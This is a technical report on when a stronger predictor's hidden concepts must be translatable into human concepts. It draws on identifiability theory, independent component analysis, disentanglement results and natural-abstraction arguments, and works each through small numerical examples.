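# Under what conditions must a stronger predictor's concepts be translatable into human concepts?

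## The question, and what it would mean to translate a concept

A predictor is any system, human or artificial, that assigns probabilities to events. Two predictors can give the same odds on everything they both observe and still explain it with different hidden quantities. The translation problem is to establish when someone who knew one predictor's hidden quantities could compute the other's. Work on this problem comes from statistics, where the central notion is identifiability, and from machine learning, the philosophy of science and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

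The case of most practical interest is a machine that predicts better than people do. Suppose a neural network forecasts which hospital patients will deteriorate better than doctors can. Anyone can read its forecasts, but the internal numbers that produce them have no labels. A doctor would like to know whether some of those numbers track infection or dehydration, and whether the rest track things that medicine could express, perhaps at length, or things for which it has no terms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post on the mathematics of shared concepts, describes matching a network's internals to things people already represent as the harder and more valuable kind of interpretability research. It also gives a second reason to care about translation. Human goals concern friends and trees rather than quantum fields, so a machine needs some version of the same concepts to pursue those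 goals.

### Observables, latents and predictions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set up the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. An *observable* is a quantity that both agents can see and make predictions about. A *latent variable*, or latent, is an unobserved quantity in one agent's model that the agent uses to explain observables. It formally represents a concept. An agent's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the observables. Writing X for the observables and Λ for the latents, the agent calculates this distribution by averaging over the latents: P(x) = Σ P(λ) P(x | λ), summing over every value λ. Alice and Bob agree on the observables when P(x) is the same for both of them at every x, even if their latents differ.

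Two people can assign the same probabilities to every outcome of two coin tosses while using different latent variables. Alice believes that someone picked the coin at random from a pair, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Bob believes that the first toss is fair and that the second copies it with probability 0.82 and otherwise lands the other way. Alice gives two heads a probability of ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, and Bob gives it ½ × 0.82 = 0.41. They also agree on the other outcomes (0.41 for two tails, 0.09 for each mixed pair), so they would value any bet on the two tosses equally. Alice's latent variable is which coin she has, and Bob's is whether the second toss copied the first.

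This report uses four measures from information theory, all in bits. *Entropy*, written H, is average uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The suit of a card from a full pack has an entropy of 2 bits, and 1 bit remains after one learns the colour. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, which is 1 bit for suit and colour. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Treating the 90% coin as fair gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits per toss. The measure is not symmetric, and treating a fair coin as the 90% coin gives about 0.74 bits.

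If the conditional entropy of one quantity given another is zero, the second determines the first. For example, a playing card's suit determines its colour, so H(colour | suit) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell use zero conditional entropy as their test for translation, and they count a small positive value as an approximate translation. If Bob's latents always let an observer infer a yes-or-no latent of Alice's with 90% confidence, the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits.

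### Rival theories of the same evidence

Philosophers encountered the difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. They call it underdetermination, meaning that the evidence may not settle which theory is true. W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher most closely associated with the idea, held that physical theories can be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent" (quoted in Bergström, *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*). By "empirically equivalent" he meant that the theories agree on all possible observations, including those nobody will ever make.

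Quine saw that the underdetermination thesis is trivial unless one says what makes two theories different. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. If neither word appears in any report of an observation, the new book implies the same observations as the old one while seeming to contradict it on nearly every page. A reader can recover the old book by swapping the words back. Quine's (1975) *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* therefore restricts the thesis to rivals that no such reinterpretation of terms can reconcile. Underdetermination is then the claim that there are two complete accounts of the world that predict equally well but cannot be translated into each other's vocabulary. Quine thought it an open question whether any such pair exists.

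Many philosophers doubt that such pairs are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses a standard example: Newtonian mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. One reply is that the velocity is an unnecessary addition that a sensible physicist would drop. The example also poses little difficulty for translation, since everything in the two theories except that velocity corresponds. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised a different objection, that new instruments keep changing what counts as observable, so theories that make the same observable predictions today may not do so later. Similarly, in the coin example, if Bob's copying rule carries on to a third toss, Bob gives three heads a probability of about 0.336 and Alice gives it 0.365. The divergence between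 their predictions is zero for two tosses and about 0.09 bits for three. More observables can distinguish some theories that previously made the same predictions, but they aren't guaranteed to distinguish every such pair.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In a 1918 address that Bergström quotes, Albert Einstein granted that many systems of physics might in theory be equally well justified, but said that in practice one has always proved superior. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, makes a similarly optimistic claim about everyday concepts and minds of any kind. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes it as the claim that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much lower-dimensional than the system itself, that these short summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide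 variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but only the six or so numbers that give its position and orientation matter to someone across the room.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth argues for the hypothesis from how children learn words. If an image is a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean.

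The argument is good evidence that people share a short list. It is weaker evidence that a machine would share it, because human agreement has an explanation more specific to humans. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that people's standards of similarity are partly innate and that natural selection brought them into harmony. Neural networks have not undergone that selection. As evidence about machines, Wentworth and Lorell point to human-interpretable structure inside networks and to successes in grafting parts of one network onto another. The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, though *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls the extent of this convergence unclear.

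Good prediction alone would not force such convergence. Wentworth points out in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt its inputs, work internally on what looks like noise, decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally. Something else has to favour shared concepts, and Wentworth suggests robustness and a tendency of training to find solutions that survive small changes. The hypothesis does not require every human concept to be natural, and Wentworth accepts that some are not. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, distinguishes the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a particular formal account of what those abstractions are. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis itself.

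### Identifiability

Mathematics can address a question that lies between Quine's worry and Wentworth's hope, namely which assumptions, added to matching predictions, leave only one possible set of latents. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when different values of it always give different distributions over the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total does not identify the basket, since one orange and eight apples cost the same as two oranges and six apples. If we also know that the shopper bought seven pieces of fruit, the basket must hold three oranges and four apples.

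A model's latents are *identifiable* if all models that give the same predictive distribution have the same latents, up to a stated class of transformations. The definition allows for these transformations because some differences between latents are only matters of convention. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal position, where no data could determine whether it should run from left to right or from right to left.

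Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. *Statistical identifiability* means that retraining a model gives the same representation (the internal numbers it computes from its input), up to a stated class of transformations. *Structural identifiability* means that the representation matches the variables that actually generated the data, again up to such a class. Their simplest illustration is a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every analyst who fits a line by least squares to enough data will get y = x − 1/6. The analysts will agree with one another but be wrong about the shape of the relationship, so agreement between models does not prove that they have found the truth. However, if every training run recovers the true variables, the runs must also match one another.

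Neither property quite fits the human case. A theorem about retraining the same architecture does not apply directly to people, because a person is not a retrained neural network. Structural identifiability would make translation possible if it held for both the human and the predictor, because two agents who had each recovered the true variables would have recovered the same ones. But translation does not strictly require truth, since two agents who share a mistaken concept can still translate it.

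### Four strengths of translation

A *translation* is a function that computes one agent's latent from the other agent's latents. Theorems differ in how much they guarantee about that function, and a single example makes them easier to compare. Suppose Alice explains a set of radio signals by a ship's distances east and north of a harbour, in kilometres.

| Strength | What holds | Latents Bob might have |
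|---|---|---|
| One-way translation | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latents | East and north in kilometres, plus the ship's speed |
| Mutual determination | Each whole set of latents is a function of the other | Distance from the harbour and compass bearing |
| Linear map | Each latent is a weighted sum of the other agent's latents, in both directions | Distances along axes pointing north-east and north-west |
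| Component-wise match | Each latent corresponds to a single latent of the other agent, up to order and scale | North and east in miles |

One-way translation is enough to answer Alice's questions from Bob's state of mind, but it leaves open what else Bob may be tracking. Mutual determination rules out anything extra, but the functions can be arbitrarily complicated, so an encrypted copy of Alice's latents would satisfy it. A linear map is far more tractable. Between two sets of 1,000 latents it has a million coefficients, which a researcher can estimate from examples. But it need not match concepts one to one, since Bob's north-east distance mixes both of Alice's distances. Only a component-wise match pairs each concept with a single counterpart, like a dictionary. Rescaling here means multiplication by a constant. Some theorems guarantee only a pairing in which each latent may also be stretched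 nonlinearly, which need not be a linear map.

The direction of translation matters as much as strength. Translating a human concept into the model's terms (human into model) requires the human latent to be a function of the model's latents. Translating a model's concept into human terms (model into human) requires the model's latent to be a function of the human ones. An agent who tracks the suits of cards can always report their colours, but an agent who tracks only colours cannot recover the suits. If a stronger predictor tracks everything people track and more, every human concept can be computed from its latents, but some of its own concepts cannot be computed from human ones. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in answer to questions people already understand, requires human-into-model translation. Whether a stronger predictor's concepts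 must be translatable into human ones is a question about model-into-human translation, and success at human-into-model translation is no evidence about it.

### What a theorem would have to cover

The basic theorems assume that both agents have the same predictive distribution. No person and network make exactly the same predictions, so a usable guarantee has to hold when predictions differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell allow for error in the conditions they place on the latents, but in their main setting the two predictive distributions are equal. Nelson and colleagues cite a result that a small KL divergence between language models' predictions does not ensure similar representations.

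A stronger predictor, by definition, makes different, better predictions than people do. One commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that tell humans very little. The reply was that the mathematics requires agreement only on some part of the world, and that the agents may learn from different sources and disagree elsewhere. This supports translation for concepts about the shared part, but not for concepts useful only for predictions that people cannot make. Even agents with the same evidence may not arrive at the same theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of later theories that the evidence they already had supported equally well.

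A translation can also exist without anyone being able to find or use it. If a network's latents were an encrypted copy of a doctor's, each set would determine the other with zero conditional entropy, but a doctor without the key could not read the network's latents. Finding a translation takes data and a search method, and using it takes a person who can learn the result. A formula with a million coefficients may be correct without helping anyone understand what the network has detected about the patient.

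## Why matching predictions do not fix the concepts behind them

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the best-understood case in which matching predictions do force latents to correspond. The usual illustration is a cocktail party. Several people talk at once, several microphones each pick up a weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. The model is x = As, where s is the latents (the voices), x is the observables (the recordings), and A is an unobserved table of weights. The function that turns latents into observables is called the *mixing function*, and here it is linear.

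### Linear mixing

Suppose the latents are statistically independent, A is invertible, and at most one latent has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Then any two such models with the same predictive distribution have the same latents up to order and scale (a component-wise match). Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. Alice and Bob might number the speakers differently or reconstruct a voice at different volumes, but each of Alice's voices would be one of Bob's.

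Intuitively, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the separate voices are the least Gaussian signals anyone can extract from the recordings. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, makes this precise with excess kurtosis, a statistic that is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If independent latents have variance one and the squares of the mixing weights add up to one, the kurtosis of the mixture is the sum of each latent's kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight. An equal mixture of two uniform latents therefore has a kurtosis of −1.2 × (¼ + ¼) = −0.6, and only an unmixed latent reaches −1.2.

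A short calculation shows why two Gaussian latents spoil the result. Rescale two recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. Apart from a possible reflection, the only thing left unknown is a rotation by some angle θ. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the densities of Alice's latents s₁ and s₂, and suppose that Bob's latents are Alice's rotated by θ. If Bob's latents are also independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of one plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. That derivative equals

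sin θ cos θ × (g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)).

It vanishes everywhere only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which just swaps the latents or flips their signs, or if g₁″ and g₂″ equal the same constant. The second case requires both latents to be Gaussian, because only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. If just one latent is Gaussian, the second derivative for the other still varies, so this case cannot occur. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the result for any number of latents with a matrix version of this argument.

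With two independent standard Gaussian latents, the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation leaves it unchanged. Bob can use axes turned by 45 degrees from Alice's and still make the same predictions. A linear map still relates their latents, but each of Bob's combines both of Alice's, so they can't be matched one to one.

### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

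Most observables, such as a photograph of a lamp and a chair, are not weighted sums of their causes. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces the table of weights with an arbitrary smooth, invertible mixing function f, so that x = f(s). This adds an unavoidable ambiguity, because independent latents stay independent when each is stretched separately. At best, each latent in one model can be matched to a single latent in the other, in some order and up to stretching.

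Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that even this is impossible if nothing limits the mixing function. There is then "always an infinity of solutions", and the solutions differ by more than order and stretching. The 1999 journal version, which later papers usually cite, contains two general ways of building false solutions, according to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022). One is a construction that Darmois published in 1952, and the other uses transformations that leave the distribution of the latents unchanged.

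The Darmois construction turns almost any data into independent components. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. The first component is a person's percentile for height, z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). The second is the person's percentile for weight among people of exactly that height, z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). At every height, the weight percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so knowing z₁ gives no information about z₂. With more variables, each new component is the next variable's percentile among cases that share all the earlier values. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the resulting components are independent even if the variables that generated the data were not.

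Bob can equally well start from weight. Suppose heights follow a bell curve around 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. At each height, weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg, around an average of 70 kg plus 0.9 kg for every centimetre above 170. Alice represents someone who is 180 cm tall and weighs 79 kg as (0.84, 0.50), meaning tall, and of average weight for that height. Bob represents the same person as (0.75, 0.77), meaning heavy, and tall for that weight. Alice's and Bob's models both have independent, evenly spread latents, and both reproduce the population exactly.

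They don't have to start from height or weight either. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that any combination of the observables can serve as the starting component. One can then stretch the components to have any distributions, including those of the true latents. Independence therefore does not single out the true latents. On that criterion alone, any observed variable could count as a hidden component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls an ["absurd case"].

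### The radius-dependent rotation

The other kind of false solution is easiest to see in two dimensions. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with the example of a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin. Suppose Alice's latents are two independent standard Gaussians, the coordinates of a point in the plane at distance r from the origin. Bob's latents are the coordinates of that point after an anticlockwise rotation of 90 degrees times r.

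| Alice's latents | Distance r | Rotation | Bob's latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 180° | (−2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 90° | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 180° | (0, −2) |

The rotation does not change the distribution, so Bob's latents, like Alice's, are two independent standard Gaussians. Alice's density at a point is (1/2π)e^(−r²/2), which depends only on the point's distance r from the origin. The rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the origin and preserves areas, so the density at each point is unchanged.

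If Alice's mixing function is f, Bob's turns each of his points back by 90 degrees times r and then applies f. The two models give the same probability to every set of observations, so no amount of data could favour one over the other.

Yet neither of Bob's latents is a function of just one of Alice's. In the top two rows of the table, Alice's second latent stays at 0, but both of Bob's latents differ between those rows. In the bottom two rows, Alice's first latent stays at 0, and both of Bob's again differ.

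The problem also arises with non-Gaussian latents. Gresele and colleagues describe a version for any independent latents with smooth densities, which converts each latent to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates or reflects the result, and converts back. A reflection of this kind relates Alice's and Bob's percentiles for height and weight.

### Which translations survive

Alice's and Bob's concepts can still be translated into each other. Bob's point is the same distance r from the origin as Alice's, so anyone who has both of his latents can calculate r, turn the point back by 90 degrees times r, and read off both of hers. The conditional entropy of each set of latents given the other is zero. Of the four strengths of translation, mutual determination holds, but the component-wise match fails. A linear map also fails, because doubling Alice's point from (1, 0) to (2, 0) moves Bob's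 from (0, 1) to (−2, 0) rather than to (0, 2).

The same reasoning applies whenever both mixing functions are invertible. If Alice's is f and Bob's is g, then f maps her latents to observables and the inverse of g maps those observables to his latents. Alice and Bob don't need to make the same predictions, as long as each set of latents corresponds one-to-one with the same observables.

Mutual determination is therefore easy to satisfy, but using it to translate can take a lot of work. To find just one of Alice's latents, Bob needs both of his own and a rule that changes with r. If each had thousands of latents, the rule for finding one of hers might use all of his.

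### When the whole sets of latents fail to correspond

If the mixing loses information, two models' latents can fail even to determine each other. Forré describes a case in linear ICA where two latents affect all the observables in the same proportions. At the cocktail party, these would be two speakers whose relative loudness is the same at every microphone. The recordings then depend only on a weighted sum of the two voices. If Alice's model has two speakers and Bob's has one combined voice, his latent is a function of hers, but not vice versa. If the sum has three independent parts, Alice could group the first two into one voice while Bob groups the last two, and neither set of latents would determine the other. Alice could also add a latent that affects no observable, and Bob's model would contain no information about it.

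Data can also depend on a latent variable without determining its value. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a computer that simulates a coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution and reporting heads if the number is positive. Each toss reveals only the sign of the number, so the chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

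The failure is more complete in the two-toss example from the start of this report. The tosses match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 whichever coin Alice has. So if her latent (the coin) and Bob's (the copying) are connected only through the tosses, neither carries any information about the other.

Most theorems about nonlinear ICA exclude such cases by assumption. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes that most earlier work requires an invertible mixing function, even when it also uses auxiliary variables. This requirement is hard to meet in the hospital example because a patient's chart contains far less information than the state of the patient's body. A doctor's idea of what is wrong may therefore not be a function of anything on the chart.

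### Unsupervised disentanglement

Machine learning researchers met the same problem under the name *disentanglement*. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor behind the data, such as the colour of a shape in a picture, changes only one of its entries. By 2018 researchers had several methods for learning such representations from unlabelled images, mostly by encouraging the entries to be independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method of this kind can work for arbitrary data.

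Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent latents z that have a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions h for which h(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of h(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere. If a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of z, that representation is completely entangled relative to another model, with latents h(z), that generates exactly the same images. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that this would not surprise readers who knew the ICA results, but they added an explicit construction of functions that mix all the latents.

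The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation (the pressure towards independence or compression), 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The researchers scored each model against the known true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

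The researchers also could not find a reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took the settings that scored best on one data set and measure and applied them to another data set and measure, the result matched or beat a randomly selected model in only 54.9% of trials. Changing the seed alone changed the scores so much that retraining clearly did not produce the same representation, so statistical identifiability also failed in practice.

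The experiments used small networks and toy images and are now mainly of historical interest, but the theorem still holds. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still describes fully unsupervised recovery as an open challenge. Since the theorem appeared, researchers have mostly studied which extra assumptions are enough for recovery. Some add information about the latents, through auxiliary variables or interventions, and some restrict the mixing function.

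Buchholz and colleagues proved that independent latents, at most one of them Gaussian, can be recovered in three or more dimensions if the mixing function preserves angles. They also proved that requiring it to preserve volumes is not enough. The radius-dependent rotation, for example, preserves areas, so this requirement does not rule it out.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a weaker condition on angles, which requires small changes in different latents to move the observables in perpendicular directions. This rules out Bob's twisted coordinates. If Alice's latents are the observables, then at Bob's point (1, 0), small increases in his two latents move the observables in directions about 148 degrees apart.

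Right angles alone do not determine the latents. One can describe a ball's position on a field by two distances along the sides or by a distance and a direction, and both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of latent values be possible, along with a technical condition on how the latents interact. They prove that the latents are then recoverable up to order and stretching, even if they are not independent. In *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, Nguyen and Fu (2025) reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the latents influence different observables in sufficiently different ways, which requires at least twice as many observables as latents.

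Simon and colleagues' theorem, which they present as a challenge to the impossibility result, is compatible with it because Locatello and colleagues allowed arbitrary mixing functions and said that real data might have helpful structure. The new theorem guarantees a match between Alice and Bob only if both of their models satisfy its conditions, and good prediction does not ensure that they do. In Simon and colleagues' tests on 720 trained models, networks with and without the right-angle constraint fitted the data equally well, but the constrained ones often recovered the true latents almost perfectly, while the unconstrained ones consistently failed to recover them.

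A training method may favour some latents without an explicit constraint. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with an approximate radius-dependent rotation and started a variational autoencoder at that solution. Training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. This is some evidence that training steers networks away from needlessly twisted coordinates, which would make the networks easier to translate into one another. But in this experiment the twisted coordinates had generated the data, so training replaced the true latents with simpler ones.

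## Side information and interventions that make hidden variables recoverable

Bob's twisted latents match Alice's predictions because Bob and Alice have only one distribution to fit. Suppose they also observe a second setting, where the mixing function is the same but Alice's first latent, s₁, has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The log density of an observation in the second setting, minus its log density in the first, is ⅜s₁² plus a constant. If Bob's latents t₁ and t₂ were independent in both settings, this difference would also be a function of t₁ plus a function of t₂. The values of s₁² at Bob's points (0, 0) and (1, 1) would then have the same sum as those at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sums are 0.04 and 1, so Bob's latents are not independent in the second setting.

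The density of an observation is the density of the latents behind it, times a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space at that point. The comparison works because this factor is the same in every setting and cancels when we divide one setting's density by another's. The ratio then depends only on how the distributions of the latents changed.

### Auxiliary variables

An *auxiliary variable* is an observed label, time index or setting that changes the distribution of the latents. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) used time as the auxiliary variable and gave the first identifiability proof for a general nonlinear mixing function. In this method, a researcher cuts a recording into segments, trains a network to predict which segment each observation came from, and uses the network's last hidden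 layer as the representation.

The proof assumes that n independent latents produce the observables through a smooth, invertible mixing function. Within segment τ, the log density of latent i is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function and λᵢ(τ) varies from segment to segment. For a Gaussian with mean zero, q(s) is −s²/2 and λ is one divided by the variance.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's score for a segment equals the log density of the observation in that segment minus its log density in the first segment, up to a constant. The score is also a weighted sum of the network's outputs h(x), because the last step of the classifier is linear. The mixing function cancels as before, which leaves

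w(τ)·h(x) + constant = Σ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(sᵢ).

There is one such equation for each segment after the first. If the latents vary in sufficiently different ways, which requires at least n + 1 segments, the equations give every q(sᵢ) as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Linear ICA can then undo the remaining linear mixture, because the q(sᵢ) are independent within a segment and can't be Gaussian, since q has a maximum.

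This recovers something like the square of each latent, without its sign. When q depends only on the size of s, as it does for the Gaussian, the sign can also be recovered up to a flip, because the observations with sᵢ = 0 form a surface that divides all possible observations in two, and either side can be called positive. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that recovering the sign may be very difficult in practice. In their simulations with 20 latents, the classifiers beat chance, but training became harder as the mixing function became more nonlinear.

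Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the approach from time segments to auxiliary variables in general. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, then proved a version for models that generate data, which they called identifiable variational autoencoders. Their theorem makes these assumptions about n latents s and an auxiliary variable u:

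- Given u, the latents are independent. The log density of latent i is a baseline plus λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(sᵢ) and a constant. The k functions T are called sufficient statistics, and none of them is a combination of the others.
- The mixing function is injective, meaning that different latents always give different observables. Noise may be added afterwards, provided that its distribution allows it to be removed mathematically.
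- There are nk + 1 settings of u for which the following matrix is invertible. Each column lists all nk of the λ values in one setting minus their values in a reference setting.

Suppose another model in the same family gives the same distribution of observables for every value of u. The theorem guarantees that the two models' statistics satisfy T(s) = A·T′(s′) + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The proof removes the noise, takes differences in log density between values of u, and multiplies by the inverse of the matrix of λ differences.

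This result alone recovers the latents' statistics only up to a linear map. Under further conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues prove that each recovered latent matches one true latent, up to order and stretching. With two or more statistics per latent, it is enough for the mixing function and the statistics to be sufficiently smooth. With only one, the statistic must also rise in some places and fall in others.

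For two Gaussian latents whose means and variances both vary, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five settings. Each latent has the statistics s and s², whose λ values are, respectively, the mean divided by the variance and −1 divided by twice the variance. In the simplest design, each setting after the first changes one quantity.

| Setting | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Change in the four λ values |
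|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | reference |
| 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | mean 0, variance ½ | mean 0, variance 1 | (0, −½, 0, 0) |
| 3 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance ½ | (0, 0, 0, −½) |

The matrix made from the last column has determinant ¼, so it is invertible. Settings that change everything at once usually work too. But if the two latents have the same variance as each other in every setting, two rows of the matrix are identical, so adding more settings can't make it invertible. If their means are also always zero, Bob's twisted latents fit every setting perfectly.

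The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Khemakhem and colleagues show that if only the means of Gaussian latents change, the linear map can't be reduced to a component-wise match. Two independent Gaussian latents with variance 1 are still independent Gaussians after a 45-degree rotation, however their means shift. The extra settings rule out the radius-dependent twist but not the plain rotation. A corrigendum withdraws the paper's claim to cover discrete data, which matters for any application to text.

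This theorem applies to two minds only if they agree on the distribution of the observables in each setting, not just overall. They must also have the same number of latents, and each mind's latents must be independent of one another within every setting. If the auxiliary variable is the hospital ward, a doctor and a network would need to make the same predictions for each ward, and each use concepts that are independent of one another among patients on the same ward. Infection and dehydration are not independent in this way, because an infection can cause dehydration.

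### Restricted mixing functions

The other way to rule out false solutions is to limit the mixing function. One well-studied limit is to require a *local isometry*, meaning that any small step in the latents moves the observables by the same distance. Rolling up a printed map is a local isometry, because distances measured along the paper do not change. Buchholz and Schölkopf describe a theorem by Horan and colleagues for this case. If two models have independent, non-Gaussian latents and locally isometric mixing functions, and give the same predictive distribution, then their latents have the same scale and differ at most in order and reflection.

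The proof has two steps. The first shows that going from Alice's latents to the observables and back to Bob's latents preserves small distances. Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that a map between two regions of the same dimension that does this everywhere must be a single rotation or reflection plus a shift. The second step uses linear ICA to remove the rotation. Only this step assumes independence, so without that assumption a linear map still relates Alice's latents to Bob's.

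No real mixing function is exactly isometric, but Buchholz and Schölkopf prove a result for approximately isometric ones. Their proof uses a fact from the mathematics of elastic materials. If a map is close to a rotation near each point, even a different rotation at each point, then it is close to a single rotation overall. Their method picks the most nearly isometric model that fits the data and then applies linear ICA. The average correlation between the recovered and true latents falls short of 1 by at most a constant times the square of the mixing function's deviation from isometry. The latents must fill one connected region, and finding the most isometric model is a hard optimisation problem.

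Some other restrictions have no useful approximate version. Theorems exist for polynomial and piecewise linear mixing functions, but such functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including one that twists the latents. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that it would then be hard to distinguish the true mixing function from an approximation to a false one using data. The twisted data in their autoencoder experiment came from a piecewise linear function that is identifiable in theory, but training did not preserve this identifiability.

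Isometry also depends on how one measures distance between observations. The usual measure for images adds up changes in pixels, so dimming the lights in a room counts as a larger change than turning a smile into a frown. A person who cares about the smile has concepts that are not isometric to pixels, even if a network's are. The theorem applies to two minds only if both minds' concepts preserve distance under the same measure.

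A different restriction, *sparsity*, limits how many latents affect each observable. Suppose infection alone affects a patient's temperature, dehydration alone affects urine output, and both affect heart rate, for a total of four links. If Bob instead uses the sum and difference of these two latents, all three readings depend on both of his latents, for a total of six. Choosing the model with the fewest links therefore recovers the original latents, up to order and stretching. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* gives a general condition of this type: for each latent, some set of observables must have only that latent in common.

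Nguyen and Fu object that every observable may depend on every latent. Their alternative allows this and instead assumes that the latents' influences are sufficiently different. Roughly, each latent must strongly raise one observable and strongly lower another. They also prove that this condition need not hold at every value of the latents. If it holds at N well-spread points and some regularity conditions are met, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

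The approach works best with many more observables than latents. In Nguyen and Fu's simulations with three latents, the average share of variance explained (R²) was 0.90 with 40 observables, 0.71 with ten and 0.55 with three, the last about as low as an ordinary autoencoder's. In their simulation of the activity of 178 mouse genes controlled by five regulators, their method recovered each regulator with an average correlation close to 1, compared with 0.66 for a method based on sparsity.

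Two minds that rely on either of these conditions would have to divide the evidence into the same observables. An object in a photograph affects a small patch of pixels, but it affects nearly all of the spatial frequencies that some image formats use to describe the same photograph. A concept that has sparse effects for one mind may likewise have dense effects for another with different senses.

### Views, environments and interventions

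Independent latents are a poor model of most things people have concepts for, because many of those things cause one another. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the latents and the causal relations among them. It relies on data collected under different conditions instead of the assumption that the latents are independent.

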